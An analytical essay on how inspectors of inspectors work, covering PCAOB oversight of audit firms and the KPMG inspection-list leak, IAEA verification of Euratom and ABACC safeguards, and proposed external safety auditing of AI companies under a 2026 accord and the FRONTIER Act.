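Inspectors also see only a small share of audits. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox, 2015) studies the years 2010 to 2013, when inspectors examined between 50 and 67 audits a year at the average Big Four firm (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC). Each of these firms issued about 740 opinions a year on companies' internal controls alone, so the average client's chance of inspection was at most about 9%. In the earlier example, where an honest auditor would lose fees worth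 200, a 9% chance of exposure deters a false report only if the penalty is at least about 2,000. The chance of inspection is higher for doubtful clients because inspectors look for them, but an inspection can also miss problems.

### Evidence that audits got better

The PCAOB inspects every American firm that audits public companies, so there are no uninspected American firms to compare them with. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux 2016) therefore studies foreign auditors. Foreign companies listed in the United States often use auditors from their own countries. The PCAOB is supposed to inspect these auditors too, but some governments refused to allow it.

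Auditors subject to inspection gave more warnings that a client might not survive and reported more material weaknesses, and their clients manipulated earnings less. The two groups of auditors had looked alike before inspections began, which helps answer the objection that countries that refuse access have worse auditors anyway. Defensiveness among auditors could explain the additional warnings but not the reduction in earnings manipulation. The effect appeared in countries with and without their own audit regulator.

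InsuranceNewsNet's *PCAOB International Inspections* cites preliminary evidence that half of the board's early reports on foreign audit firms identified deficient audits and two-thirds identified defects in quality control. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, found that a first inspection also improved these firms' work for non-US-listed clients from 55 countries. This suggests that inspected firms changed how they worked in general, not only on audits the board might inspect.

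DeFond and Lennox studied American audit firms using inspectors' reports. Auditors of larger US companies must give an opinion on internal controls, the procedures a company uses to catch errors in its accounts. If the controls have a material weakness, the opinion must be adverse. Adverse opinions became rarer after 2005, and the SEC suspected that auditors were missing weaknesses. In 2010 the PCAOB told its inspectors to examine this part of the audit more closely.

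| Big Four firms | 2005 | 2010 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse opinions, all clients | 10.0% | 1.9% | 3.6% |
| Adverse opinions, clients that later had to correct that year's accounts | 19.9% | 3.8% | 9.0% |
| Inspected audits with internal-control deficiencies | – | 3.8% | 32.7% |

The second row is the most informative, because a company whose accounts were materially wrong almost certainly had weak controls. Auditors became more likely to report those weaknesses after 2010, but even in 2013 they gave about nine in ten of these companies a clean opinion.

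The timing alone is weak evidence, since companies' controls may also have changed. DeFond and Lennox therefore used 13,933 opinions to test whether each audit firm became stricter after inspectors criticised it more. They controlled for lasting differences between firms and for changes that affected all firms in the same year. The predicted chance of an adverse opinion was 2.0% after a report with few deficiencies (the 10th percentile) and 5.2% after one with many (the 90th percentile).

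The additional adverse opinions went disproportionately to clients that were misstating their accounts, and firms that had issued more of them did not get better inspection reports afterwards. Both findings suggest that firms were not issuing them just to please the inspectors. Audit fees also rose, as they would if auditors were doing more work, but the increase was not statistically significant at the smaller firms, which are inspected every three years.

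Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020), in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, tested whether investors trusted audited profits more once auditors came under inspection. When a company announces surprising profits, its share price usually moves, and it should move further if investors believe the figure. Inspections started at different times for different auditors, and DeFond and Lennox note that most foreign audit firms with US-listed clients were first inspected later than most American ones. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett found that share prices responded more strongly to profit surprises after a company's auditor had come under inspection.

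The staggered timing makes it harder to attribute this result to the rest of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. But the result reflects investors' beliefs about auditors, which can be wrong, as their beliefs about credit ratings were before 2008. The evidence on misstatements is more direct.

### What a deficiency rate measures

The board's best-known statistic is the share of inspected audits in which the auditor had too little evidence for its opinion. Ciferi's *PCAOB inspection findings common deficiencies* puts the 2024 rate at 39% across all firms, 61% at firms inspected every three years, and 20% at the Big Four, down from 26% in 2023. PCAOB's *Staff Update 2024 Inspection Activities Spotlight* (2025) calls the year's decline a tangible improvement.

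Inspectors deliberately pick risky audits, so the deficiency rate they report can't show how many of a firm's audits are deficient. Suppose a firm performs 700 audits, and 30% of the 100 riskiest and 5% of the rest are deficient, or about 9% overall. If inspectors pick 50 audits from the risky group, they will report a rate of about 30%. If they pick 25 from the risky group and 25 at random from all the firm's audits the next year, the rate will fall to about 19%, even though the auditors have changed nothing.

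Changes in what inspectors look for matter just as much. The rate in the table rose from 3.8% to 32.7% while auditors were apparently getting better at judging internal controls, so a rising rate can mean that oversight is working. Comparing two similar firms in the same year is safer, although inspectors may still have picked harder audits at one of them.

Defenders of the audit firms sometimes wrongly treat deficiencies as harmless. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents the firms, found that inspectors judged 1,451 of 4,668 audits deficient between 2009 and 2022, but that only 37 inspections led to a major correction of the accounts. An article from NACD, the US association of company directors, concludes that inspections confirm the audit opinion 99% of the time. This goes too far, because inspectors don't re-audit the company and so usually can't tell whether its accounts are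 wrong. Accounts can also be right even when the auditor hasn't checked them properly, so the small number of corrections doesn't show that the deficiencies were harmless.

### Cost and box-ticking

Auditors have also complained, in interviews with researchers, that most deficiencies are differences of professional judgement and that inspectors lack the expertise and incentives to find the faults that matter, according to the published version of DeFond and Lennox's paper (2017). They also say that inspectors penalise missing paperwork even when the auditors did the work. If that is right, firms will spend their time documenting audits instead of thinking about the client.

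The PCAOB replies that it reports a deficiency only when the auditor failed to gather enough evidence, not when two reasonable people might disagree. A firm that forgot to document a test can point to other evidence that it did the test, although its word alone is not enough. The internal-control results are also evidence against the complaint, because better filing wouldn't have led auditors to find more weaknesses at companies with misstated accounts. But those results concern one part of the audit that inspectors were emphasising, and auditors may still have wasted effort elsewhere.

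Inspections seem to put more pressure on individual auditors than on their firms. American audit firms don't lose significant market share after a bad report, and clients show little interest in the details. But auditors care a great deal, because a bad inspection harms their pay and promotion prospects. That may encourage defensive paperwork, but it also gives auditors a personal reason not to go easy on clients.

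The PCAOB's 2026 budget is about $5 for every $1 million of the US stock market's value, which Logothetis puts at $75 trillion. Most of the real cost of oversight is the extra hours that auditors work and companies pay for. The first US standard for internal-control audits was so expensive that the PCAOB's own inspectors found it inefficient, and the board replaced it with a cheaper one in 2007. The share of Big Four clients receiving adverse opinions then fell from 6.3% in 2007 to 1.9% in 2010. The board had fixed a real cost problem, but by 2010 auditors had probably become too lax.

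### How KPMG got the inspection lists

Some of the PCAOB's own staff proved corruptible. In 2015, KPMG's American firm, worried about its poor inspection results, hired a PCAOB official who had helped to inspect it. The official brought confidential documents and told new colleagues which of KPMG's audits the board was about to examine. A second PCAOB employee soon joined KPMG too. A third, who stayed at the board but hoped for a job at KPMG, passed on the lists of planned inspections for 2016 and 2017.

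KPMG staff used the 2016 list to revisit audits on which the firm had already issued its opinion and improve the work papers before the inspectors arrived. The scheme ended in early 2017, when a KPMG partner who had received a tip reported it inside the firm. KPMG then told the regulators about the leak, which the PCAOB had not discovered itself.

This collusion differed from that in most models of corrupt superiors because nobody had to suppress a finding. The leak was also more valuable. In the two-by-two game with a fine of 100, an inspectee who faces a random inspection one round in five gains nothing on average from violating. An inspectee who knows the schedule can violate in the other four rounds without getting caught and gains an average of 16 per round. The inspections still happen, and their results look better than before.

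The side payment was a career, as in De Chiara and Schwarz's theory of capture.

In June 2019, KPMG agreed to pay the SEC $50 million. Linford & Co's *What is the PCAOB?* lists the revision of work papers among the reasons for the penalty. The settlement also covered auditors who had shared answers to internal training exams. Prosecutors charged six people, and several pleaded guilty. In March 2019, a jury found a former KPMG executive and the employee who had stayed at the PCAOB guilty of wire fraud.

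Courts later threw out those two KPMG convictions, after a federal appeals court decided in an unrelated case in December 2022 that a regulator's confidential plans are not "property" under the fraud laws. The ruling weakened the threat of prison for anyone who sells an inspection list. An upper layer needs specific penalties for its own staff, because the general law of fraud may not provide them.

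Even without a leak, auditors can sometimes predict where inspectors will look. Audit firms run their own internal inspections, and Aobdia and Petacchi, in *Do Audit Firms' Internal Inspection Programs Have Teeth?*, found that partners could predict when these inspections would happen and which of their audits would be covered. Teams then concentrated their effort on the audit that the firm later inspected.

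### China's refusal

Even an honest inspectorate that keeps its inspection lists secret can't check audits it has no access to. For years China treated audit work papers as possible state secrets and did not let the PCAOB inspect them, while Chinese companies raised billions of dollars from American investors. The risk became clearer in 2020, when the coffee chain Luckin admitted to inventing hundreds of millions of dollars of sales.

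Congress passed a law that December to ban trading in companies whose auditors the board could not inspect for three years in a row, and later shortened the period to two. With roughly 200 companies at risk, Chinese regulators signed an agreement in August 2022. More than 30 PCAOB staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong that autumn examining files from KPMG's firm in mainland China and PwC's in Hong Kong. In December the board announced it had obtained full access for the first time.

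The inspectors found serious deficiencies in all four of the KPMG audits they examined and three of the four PwC audits. Eight audits are too few to estimate how common deficiencies are, and the inspectors had chosen these for their risk. But the results are consistent with Lamoreaux's finding that auditors work less carefully when inspectors can't examine their work. The threat to remove the companies from American markets secured access for inspectors within two years, after a decade of negotiation had failed, probably because refusal would have hurt companies that Beijing wanted to protect.

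### The board since 2025

A provision in a 2025 budget bill would have closed the PCAOB within about a year and given its work to the SEC. The House passed the bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214, according to TXCPA's *Saved by the Byrd Rule* (2025). Journal of Accountancy's *Elimination of PCAOB can't remain in budget bill, Senate official rules* reports that in June the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the provision changed policy rather than the budget, so it would have needed 60 votes. The Senate then dropped the provision.

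A merger would have removed a layer from the chain of inspection. The models of corrupt superiors suggest that the number of layers matters less than whether the inspectors directly above the audit firms are honest and well funded. Since the bill failed, the SEC has changed the board's people and budget but has not abolished it.

The PCAOB's new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired partner of EY, and the SEC named three other new members at the same time, according to JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*. *PCAOB swears in board member Kyle Hauptman* (Hagy, 2026) reports that Hauptman, one of the three, took office in August 2026. Logothetis is the first permanent chair to have audited public companies. Someone with four decades in the profession knows where audits go wrong, but may also share the profession's views about which faults matter.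 However, a retired partner has little reason to seek a job at an audit firm.

The board's budget for 2026 was $362.1 million, 9.4% less than in 2025, and the fee it collects fell by 18.4% (Ho, 2026, *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending*). The chair's salary fell by 52% and other members' by 42%. SEC chair Paul Atkins justified the cuts partly by citing the risk of excessive burdens on audit firms (CFO Brew, 2026, *PCAOB budget and salaries slashed*). In November 2026 the board approved a $350 million budget for 2027, which still needs the SEC's consent (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). That would be about 12% below the 2025 level. The board also planned to close its office for investors' interests (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

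Becker and Stigler would have worried about the salary cuts, because a well-paid inspector has more to lose. But the cuts applied to board members, and the KPMG leak came from staff.

Inspections are changing too. Logothetis wants them to focus on each firm's system of quality control and use individual audits mainly to show whether that system works. The board now draws conclusions about a whole firm from a small, non-statistical sample, which Logothetis rightly calls a limitation. It will still review individual files, perhaps more than before. The law, as published in Justia's *2019 US Code* (2019), requires inspectors to review both individual audits and the quality control system.

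Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026) reports that, under the plan, inspectors would use the firms' own assessments to decide which clients to look at. A firm that colludes with a client is unlikely to flag that client as risky, and Aobdia and Petacchi's results suggest that internal inspections can overstate audit quality. In June 2026 the board also proposed dropping a rule that would have made the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. If both changes went ahead, inspectors would rely more on the firms' systems, and fewer outsiders would check those systems.

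A greater focus on quality control could also make inspections less transparent, because the law keeps quality-control criticisms private for a year. Logothetis says that the board doesn't intend to hide findings and can publish useful information about individual audits without breaking the rule. The first reports under the new system will show whether it does.

The five-year plan that Umesh describes also directs enforcement towards misconduct that has caused demonstrable financial harm. This makes sense for a board with less money, but most false reports never cause visible harm. If auditors expect punishment only after a client collapses, they will think it much less likely that they will be punished for a false report.

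### Britain's unfinished reform

The United Kingdom has a similar arrangement with a weaker legal basis. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC) inspects the auditors of listed companies, banks and insurers. Unlike the PCAOB, it grades each audit it inspects and publishes its main criticisms of the largest firms' quality controls without waiting a year. British investors therefore learn more about a firm's weaknesses, but the firm has less to gain from fixing them quietly.

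The construction company Carillion collapsed in January 2018 after KPMG had audited it for 19 years. Later that year, a government review led by John Kingman recommended replacing the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) with a stronger regulator answerable to Parliament. The FRC relied largely on voluntary payments from the companies and accountants it dealt with, and it could not discipline directors who weren't accountants.

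The Carillion case also exposed the weakness of inspecting files. KPMG staff had given the FRC's inspectors meeting minutes and other documents made up for the inspection, and the inspectors did not notice. KPMG later discovered the deception and reported it, and in 2022 a tribunal fined the firm £14.4 million.

Successive governments accepted the need for a new regulator, to be called the Audit, Reporting and Governance Authority. They consulted on it in 2021 and promised a draft bill in 2024. The government dropped the bill in early 2026, and the FRC remains the regulator.

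## How does the IAEA check the inspectors of Euratom and ABACC?

The IAEA, which verifies that countries don't turn civil nuclear material into weapons, also has to check inspectors who work for groups of governments. Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, inspects nuclear material in EU states under a treaty that took effect in 1958. The Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) has inspected plants in both countries since 1992. Both bodies' inspectors count containers, measure their contents and compare the results with the operator's books.

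Outsiders need some assurance that Euratom or ABACC would report a member that was secretly diverting nuclear material for weapons. During the negotiation of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s, the Soviet Union objected that inspection by Euratom would amount to self-inspection.

Euratom's inspectors have considerable independence from any single government. They work for the European Commission, and operators report to the Commission directly. Anne-Friederike Mildenstein, a Commission legal officer, argues in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 114* (2026) that this makes inspections as independent as possible. The Commission consults a state only before an inspector's first assignment there. If someone blocks an inspection, the president of the EU's Court of Justice rules within three days on whether to compel it. The Commission can also punish operators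 itself, with measures ranging from a warning to taking away their nuclear material.

These powers work well against a company, but they are less reassuring if several governments want to protect a fellow government, because those governments nominate the commissioners and help set the budget.

### Verifying another inspector's findings

In the early 1970s the IAEA adopted INFCIRC/153 (an "information circular") as its model for safeguards agreements under the treaty. A country keeps its own system of accounting and control, and the IAEA verifies that system's findings, partly through its own measurements and observations. The IAEA can inspect less where the system is good. According to an IAEA article on the Euratom agreement, one criterion for the amount of inspection is how far a plant's operator is "functionally independent" of the system that controls it, so governments have a reason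 to keep the two separate.

INFCIRC/193, the *Text of the Agreement* (1973) between the IAEA, Euratom and Euratom's non-nuclear-weapon member states, applies the model to Euratom. The IAEA must verify Euratom's findings, but both must avoid unnecessary duplication. A protocol requires the IAEA to do its routine work by watching Euratom's inspectors wherever that is enough. The IAEA can do more during a visit if this is essential and urgent and could not have been foreseen. The agreed amount of inspection at each plant is a maximum under normal conditions.

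INFCIRC/435, the IAEA's *1991 Agreement* with Argentina, Brazil and ABACC, contains almost the same duty to verify as the Euratom agreement, but its protocol gives more weight to independence. The protocol's first listed principle is that ABACC and the IAEA each reach their own conclusions. It states no preference for watching ABACC's inspections, and it doesn't set the agreed amount of inspection as a maximum.

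Under both agreements, the inspected countries can object to individual IAEA inspectors, and the matter goes to the IAEA's board only if repeated refusals get in the way of inspections. A government could use this to keep out inspectors known to be strict, although it can't choose their replacements. Argentina and Brazil also have seats on the committee that reviews how much inspection each plant receives. ABACC most recently hosted the committee on 3 November 2026.

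### The New Partnership Approach

At plants handling low-enriched or natural uranium, the IAEA at first used as many inspectors as Euratom did, to observe Euratom's inspectors at work. At more sensitive plants, such as those with plutonium, inspectors from the two agencies worked in joint teams.

The duplication took a lot of extra work. *Safeguards in the European Union*, an article by two IAEA officials, Thorstensen and Chitumbo, gives the example of a uranium fuel plant that took up 450 days of IAEA inspectors' time a year, and a plant making fuel from mixed uranium and plutonium that took up 650. In 1990 the IAEA and Euratom together probably took more than 600 samples for analysis, when about half would have been enough. They were also developing separate video systems.

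In April 1992 the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, and Euratom's commissioner signed the New Partnership Approach. Its main principle was "one job, one person", meaning that one inspector from either body would do a task that both bodies had been doing, with some quality control. At ordinary reactors, for example, one inspector from either body could carry out the quarterly inspections between annual stocktakes. The two bodies would also share laboratories, training and equipment.

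IAEA inspection at a German uranium fuel plant fell from 450 days a year to 65. Across the Euratom countries it fell from about 3,000 days to 1,200, partly because two large facilities closed.

The savings put the IAEA's independence at risk. If the one person doing a job works for Euratom, the IAEA no longer sees the work being done. At the plants with joint teams, the change replaced something like Mishra's parallel inspectors with a hierarchy. Blix told the IAEA's board in June 1992 that a genuine partnership would be acceptable, but "a delegation of our safeguards tasks" would not. The IAEA had to keep its access to all the information it needed and draw its own conclusions.

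In an article for the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, Mildenstein raises the opposite worry, that the IAEA might do the job without Euratom. She considers this legally doubtful because the agreement depends on cooperation between the two. An outsider who distrusts Euratom would worry less about the IAEA working alone.

### Shared cameras and laboratories

When its inspectors aren't present, the IAEA has to rely on cameras, seals and measuring devices, which the regional body may own or install. ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) counts 80 surveillance cameras in Brazil and Argentina, of which ABACC owns 47. The IAEA and ABACC also audit plants' records with software that ABACC developed, so an error in the software could mislead both.

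Authentication means checking that data from shared equipment are genuine. Under the New Partnership Approach, Euratom inspectors could install and remove sealed cameras at reactors. A tamper-indicating seal shows whether anyone has opened the unit. Another device records the camera's location, so that nobody can substitute footage of a storeroom where nothing is happening. IAEA and Euratom staff then reviewed the recordings together in Luxembourg. Modern digital cameras can also sign each image with a secret key, which makes later changes detectable. These measures cannot reveal whether someone staged the scene in front of the camera.

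Laboratories need checking too. According to ABACC's *Annual Technical Meeting*, the IAEA hosted a meeting in October 2025 on a test in which laboratories around the world, including some from ABACC's network, had analysed identical samples. Such a test can reveal poor equipment or methods. It is less likely to detect deliberate falsification, because a laboratory that knows it is being tested can report its results for that test honestly.

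### Rechecking a random sample

Suppose a store holds 200 containers, and the regional body has certified the records for all of them. Ten of the records are false because someone has removed material. The IAEA picks 50 containers at random and measures them with its own instruments, which always reveal a false record.

The chance that the first container is sound is 190/200. If it is, the chance for the second is 189/199, and so on. Multiplying the first 50 fractions gives about 0.05, so the IAEA has a 95% chance of finding at least one false record. With a sample of 20, the chance is 66%.

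The result depends heavily on the number of false records. If a diverter can get enough material from a single container, a sample of 50 will catch the false record only a quarter of the time. The IAEA therefore has to look more closely where each container holds a lot of weapons-usable material.

The chance also falls if the regional body can influence the sample or the instrument:

| What the regional body can do | Chance of finding a false record |
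|---|---|
| Nothing | 95% |
| Learn the sample in advance half the time, and hide the problem when it does | 47% |
| Keep eight of the ten false records out of the draw | 45% |
| Alter the instrument used on 40 of the 50 containers so that it confirms the records | 41% |
| Alter the instrument used on all 50 | 0% |

A larger sample helps in most of these cases, but not in the last one, because the IAEA could measure all 200 containers with the altered instrument and still find nothing. Measuring just ten containers with its own instrument would bring the chance of detection back to 41%.

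The Euratom agreement leaves some room for these problems. Under INFCIRC/193, Euratom gives the IAEA an advance list of the items to be inspected, based on what the operator has told Euratom. The IAEA needs a list to draw a sample, but it can't sample a container left off the list. It can check the list against the plant's accounts and other countries' reports of shipments to the plant. The two bodies also agree in advance on how to choose items at random, which is harmless as long as nobody can predict which items will be chosen.

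The IAEA and the regional body normally take their samples together, from the same randomly selected batches. This saves effort and makes their laboratories' results easy to compare. But it is a weaker check than Gujarat's backchecks, because anyone who tampers with the joint sample deceives both bodies at once. In Gujarat, a second team visited unannounced and took its own readings.

The timing of an inspection can leak as well. For some random inspections, the IAEA gives Euratom 24 to 48 hours' notice, and Euratom keeps inspectors on standby so it can take part. Euratom counted 82 unannounced or short-notice inspections in 2020 and 62 in 2021. The IAEA also made some unannounced visits alone, without telling the Commission beforehand. The rules for surprise visits are still in dispute, but the leak of the PCAOB's inspection lists to KPMG shows the value of visits that the lower body doesn't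 know about.

### Inspectors from a rival country

At ABACC, Argentine and Brazilian inspectors examine plants in each other's countries, a protection that Euratom lacks. Under military rule, both countries had run nuclear programmes outside international inspection, and each suspected the other of wanting a bomb. They agreed on reciprocal inspections in November 1990, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

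ABACC carried out 112 inspections in 2024, 17 of them unannounced, and 119 in 2025. Brazil and Argentina share control of the agency equally. Each appoints two of the four members of its governing commission and supplies half of its 12-person secretariat, and the two top officials swap roles every year.

Rivalry should make an inspector more expensive to bribe. In the running example, an inspector and inspectee who hide a violation avoid a fine of 100, but they give up a reward of 10 and run a one-in-ten risk of losing 350 between them. On average, they gain 55 to share. If hiding the violation would also do the inspector more than 55 of harm on average, no bribe can leave both better off. A Brazilian bomb would threaten Argentina, so an Argentine inspector has something to lose from covering one up. But one person bears only a tiny part of a national loss, so the stronger deterrent is probably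 the damage to the inspector's career and reputation at home.

Cross-inspection also gives Argentina and Brazil an opportunity to overlook each other's violations. American audit firms reviewed one another for years, and no large firm ever failed a review. Secret bargains hold best between parties that expect to deal with each other indefinitely, as these two governments do.

Whether they would want such a bargain depends on how much they fear each other. Suppose each country values a secret weapons programme at 60 but would lose 100 if its neighbour had one. Overlooking both programmes would leave each country 40 worse off. If relations improved and the loss fell to 40, the same bargain would leave each 20 better off. Friendlier neighbours should also have less use for weapons, but a government might still want them for prestige or because of a third country.

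ABACC's inspectors may have more in common with each other than their governments do. They work in the nuclear industry in their own countries, and ABACC calls them in for particular missions. ABACC says this makes them more effective, and they certainly know what to look for. But they may also sympathise with the people they inspect, who do similar jobs. They also come from a fairly small pool, with ABACC using 27 Brazilian and 28 Argentine inspectors in 2024.

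Nobody has tested how much cross-inspection contributes, because ABACC has never sent inspectors to plants in their own country for comparison. The IAEA is the main protection against a bargain between the governments of Argentina and Brazil, because the agency has no weapons programme of its own to bargain over.

### What the second layer has found

There is no documented case of Euratom or ABACC colluding with a country or an operator to hide a diversion. This is only moderately reassuring, because successful collusion would stay secret and both agreements restrict what the IAEA can publish about its inspections.

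The most informative public case involves an apparently honest mistake. IAEA inspectors visiting a site in an EU state found nuclear material that was missing from the accounts. The operator had reported it as used up, discarded or transferred to waste, but it was still there, badly stored. Mildenstein argues that this was not a diversion and blames the operator's unreliable accounting. The IAEA took no enforcement action itself but gave the information to the Commission, which issued a public warning in June 2021.

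The case suggests that the second layer helps, since the IAEA found material that Euratom's accounts had missed. It also helped that Euratom could punish an operator directly, which the IAEA can't do. The case is weaker evidence on whether Euratom would have acted if it had found the material first and nobody else had known.

### Brazil and Argentina without the Additional Protocol

The inspectors found that material by using the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that lets the IAEA look for material and activities a country hasn't declared. It sometimes allows visits at less than two hours' notice. The EU's version took effect in 2004. This matters for collusion because even honest checks of a regional body's records can't reveal a plant missing from those records.

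Brazil and Argentina had no Additional Protocol in force at the end of 2024. They have long resisted pressure to accept one, partly because they regard ABACC as sufficient. In 2011 they won some support from the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), whose members coordinate their rules for nuclear exports. The group normally expects a country to have the protocol before buying technology for enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel. But until a country adopts the protocol, the group will accept a regional accounting and control arrangement that the IAEA's board has approved, a description that fits ABACC.

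This compromise was politically convenient, but the two safeguards serve different purposes. Cross-inspection makes it harder to falsify records at known plants, while the protocol gives inspectors a right to look elsewhere. ABACC takes environmental samples (56 in 2024), and traces of uranium in them can reveal undeclared enrichment, but they are most useful at or near places that inspectors already visit.

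### Fuel for Brazil's submarine

Brazil is building a nuclear-powered submarine, and it began talks with the IAEA in 2022 about how to safeguard the fuel. The treaties allow countries without nuclear weapons to use nuclear material for propulsion. Under INFCIRC/435, special procedures replace the ordinary ones while the material is in use for propulsion. Brazil has to tell the IAEA the total quantity and composition of the material, but the arrangement can't require the IAEA to approve the activity or give it classified knowledge. Ordinary safeguards resume when the material returns to other nuclear activities.

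The Euratom agreement is looser because it suspends safeguards completely while a country uses material for a permitted military purpose. Inspectors can't draw a random sample from fuel inside a submarine's reactor. If they have to wait years to measure it again, a false record could go unnoticed for that long.

Rivalry between Argentina and Brazil may not help much with Brazil's naval fuel. Argentina has an obvious reason to watch it closely, but both countries wanted to preserve the right to nuclear propulsion when they negotiated the agreement. An Argentine government that wants to keep that option may hesitate to demand strict rules for Brazil.

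In December 2025, the Brazilian navy also helped to teach a course on inspecting the country's enrichment plants. ABACC says that six of its inspectors and six from the IAEA attended. Inspectors need to understand the plants, and the people who developed the technology are the obvious teachers, but an inspectee who trains its inspectors can influence what they think is worth checking.

### Britain after Euratom

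Britain left Euratom in January 2020, and Euratom's safeguards stopped applying there at the end of that year. Britain's own Office for Nuclear Regulation now inspects its civil plants. As a recognised nuclear-weapon state, Britain accepts IAEA safeguards voluntarily, and the IAEA chooses which of the eligible plants to inspect.

Britain therefore lost an inspectorate that didn't answer to its government. Euratom had been willing to use its powers there. Four of the first eight operators that the Commission punished, between 1990 and 2006, were British, including the one at the large Sellafield site, though seven of the eight penalties were only warnings. There is no evidence that the British regulator is more lenient, but nobody from outside the country routinely checks its work at plants the IAEA doesn't select.

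### The IAEA's latest conclusions

The IAEA and the regional bodies announce their conclusions separately. In 2024, ABACC's secretariat found no evidence that either Brazil or Argentina had broken its commitments. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that, for the same year, the IAEA concluded that declared material had remained in peaceful use in 31 countries with comprehensive safeguards but no Additional Protocol. Brazil and Argentina are in this group.

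For countries with the protocol, the IAEA can draw the broader conclusion that all their nuclear material remained in peaceful use. In its report for 2025, the IAEA drew this conclusion for 75 countries and was still evaluating another 63, according to the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS.

A favourable conclusion means more if the IAEA is willing to withhold one. It withheld one for Iran, which had not given inspectors access to nuclear sites damaged by military attacks. The IAEA's *GOV/2026/33* (2026) records a warning to Iran in January 2026 that, without declarations and access, the agency could not rule out the diversion of declared material. According to the Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, the agency then drew no conclusion about the previously declared material at key Iranian facilities, including highly enriched uranium. Iran has no regional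 inspectorate, so the IAEA has not yet had to decide whether to contradict one publicly, which would be harder.

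## How independent are the auditors of AI companies?

The PCAOB inspects the firms that audit American companies' accounts, but no federal body inspects the firms that check AI companies' safety work. Most of these checks are voluntary, as is the biggest promise to expand them, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page document about the most capable models on 29 September 2026.

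### The White House accord

The accord described in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) commits each company to four layers of control. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and so does an independent external auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure problems get fixed.

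Each company picks its own auditor and presumably pays for the audit, since the accord names no other source of funding. The accord names only the board committee as a recipient of the auditor's findings. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it also leaves open who is qualified to do the work, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest. The accord sets no penalty for a company that breaks its promise. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements, and that Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves.

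This is hierarchical inspection with the inspected company's own board at the top. In financial auditing, too, an independent committee of directors hires the auditor of an American listed company, but that auditor also answers to the PCAOB. Directors may want accurate information for their own protection, though some depend on the person they oversee. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes and can replace any director.

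The September text set no deadlines. The White House announced some on 3 December, after its AI task force met the companies. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, took xAI's place. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees review compliance by then. Semafor's report on the meeting, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), still describes the accord as nonbinding.

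Companies have only four weeks to find an auditor, so they will probably turn to people they already work with. They must also hire the auditor a month before the standards for the controls are due. An auditor that helps write those standards will later have to judge its own work. Stan (2026), in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*, adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

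### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a much more detailed bill in July 2026. The July text, U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would create two kinds of outside examination, one by an ordinary auditor and one by an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body licensed by the Commerce Department.

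| | Compliance audit | IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered (over three years) | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development |
| Main question | Did the developer follow its own safety framework? | Are the framework and safeguards adequate? |
| Frequency | Yearly | At least every six months |
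| Who chooses the examiner | The developer | The developer, among licensed IVOs |
| Who gets the report first | The developer | The developer and the government, simultaneously |
| Rule on conflicts of interest | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and pay can't depend on the results | The Commerce Department would write the rules |

The largest developers would need both a compliance auditor and an IVO. Under the July bill, the clearest conflict rules apply to the compliance auditor, who has the narrower job. The department would have 180 days to write rules on IVOs' conflicts of interest and on disclosing their funding. It could license only applicants that had shown their independence from the AI industry.

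Banning pay that depends on results prevents a bonus for a clean report, but a developer can hire a different auditor next year. In the earlier auditee-pays example, the fee was fixed, but keeping the client was still worth 200 to the auditor.

The bill does weaken another kind of side payment, which is access. Auditors and IVOs would have a legal right to the records, staff and systems they need, so a developer would find it harder to punish a harsh report by withholding them. A developer could still restrict note-taking and copying during a compliance audit, or require the auditor to read documents on its premises. An IVO would have to describe any serious limit on its access in its report.

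Sending IVO reports to the government and the developer at the same time also helps, because the developer couldn't withhold a finding the way a borrower can withhold a poor credit rating. The developer would publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days, and officials could challenge excessive redactions.

However, an IVO's central judgement would be very soft information. Under the bill, mitigation of catastrophic risk is acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh that risk. Honest experts could easily disagree about whether they do, so an IVO that wanted to please a client would seldom have to write anything provably false. The compliance auditor's question has a firmer answer, but the auditor checks the developer against a framework that the developer writes itself.

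### What an IVO would have to lose

The Commerce Department would have to revoke an IVO's licence if the IVO lost its independence, or if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. An IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This would give IVOs a good reason to report problems.

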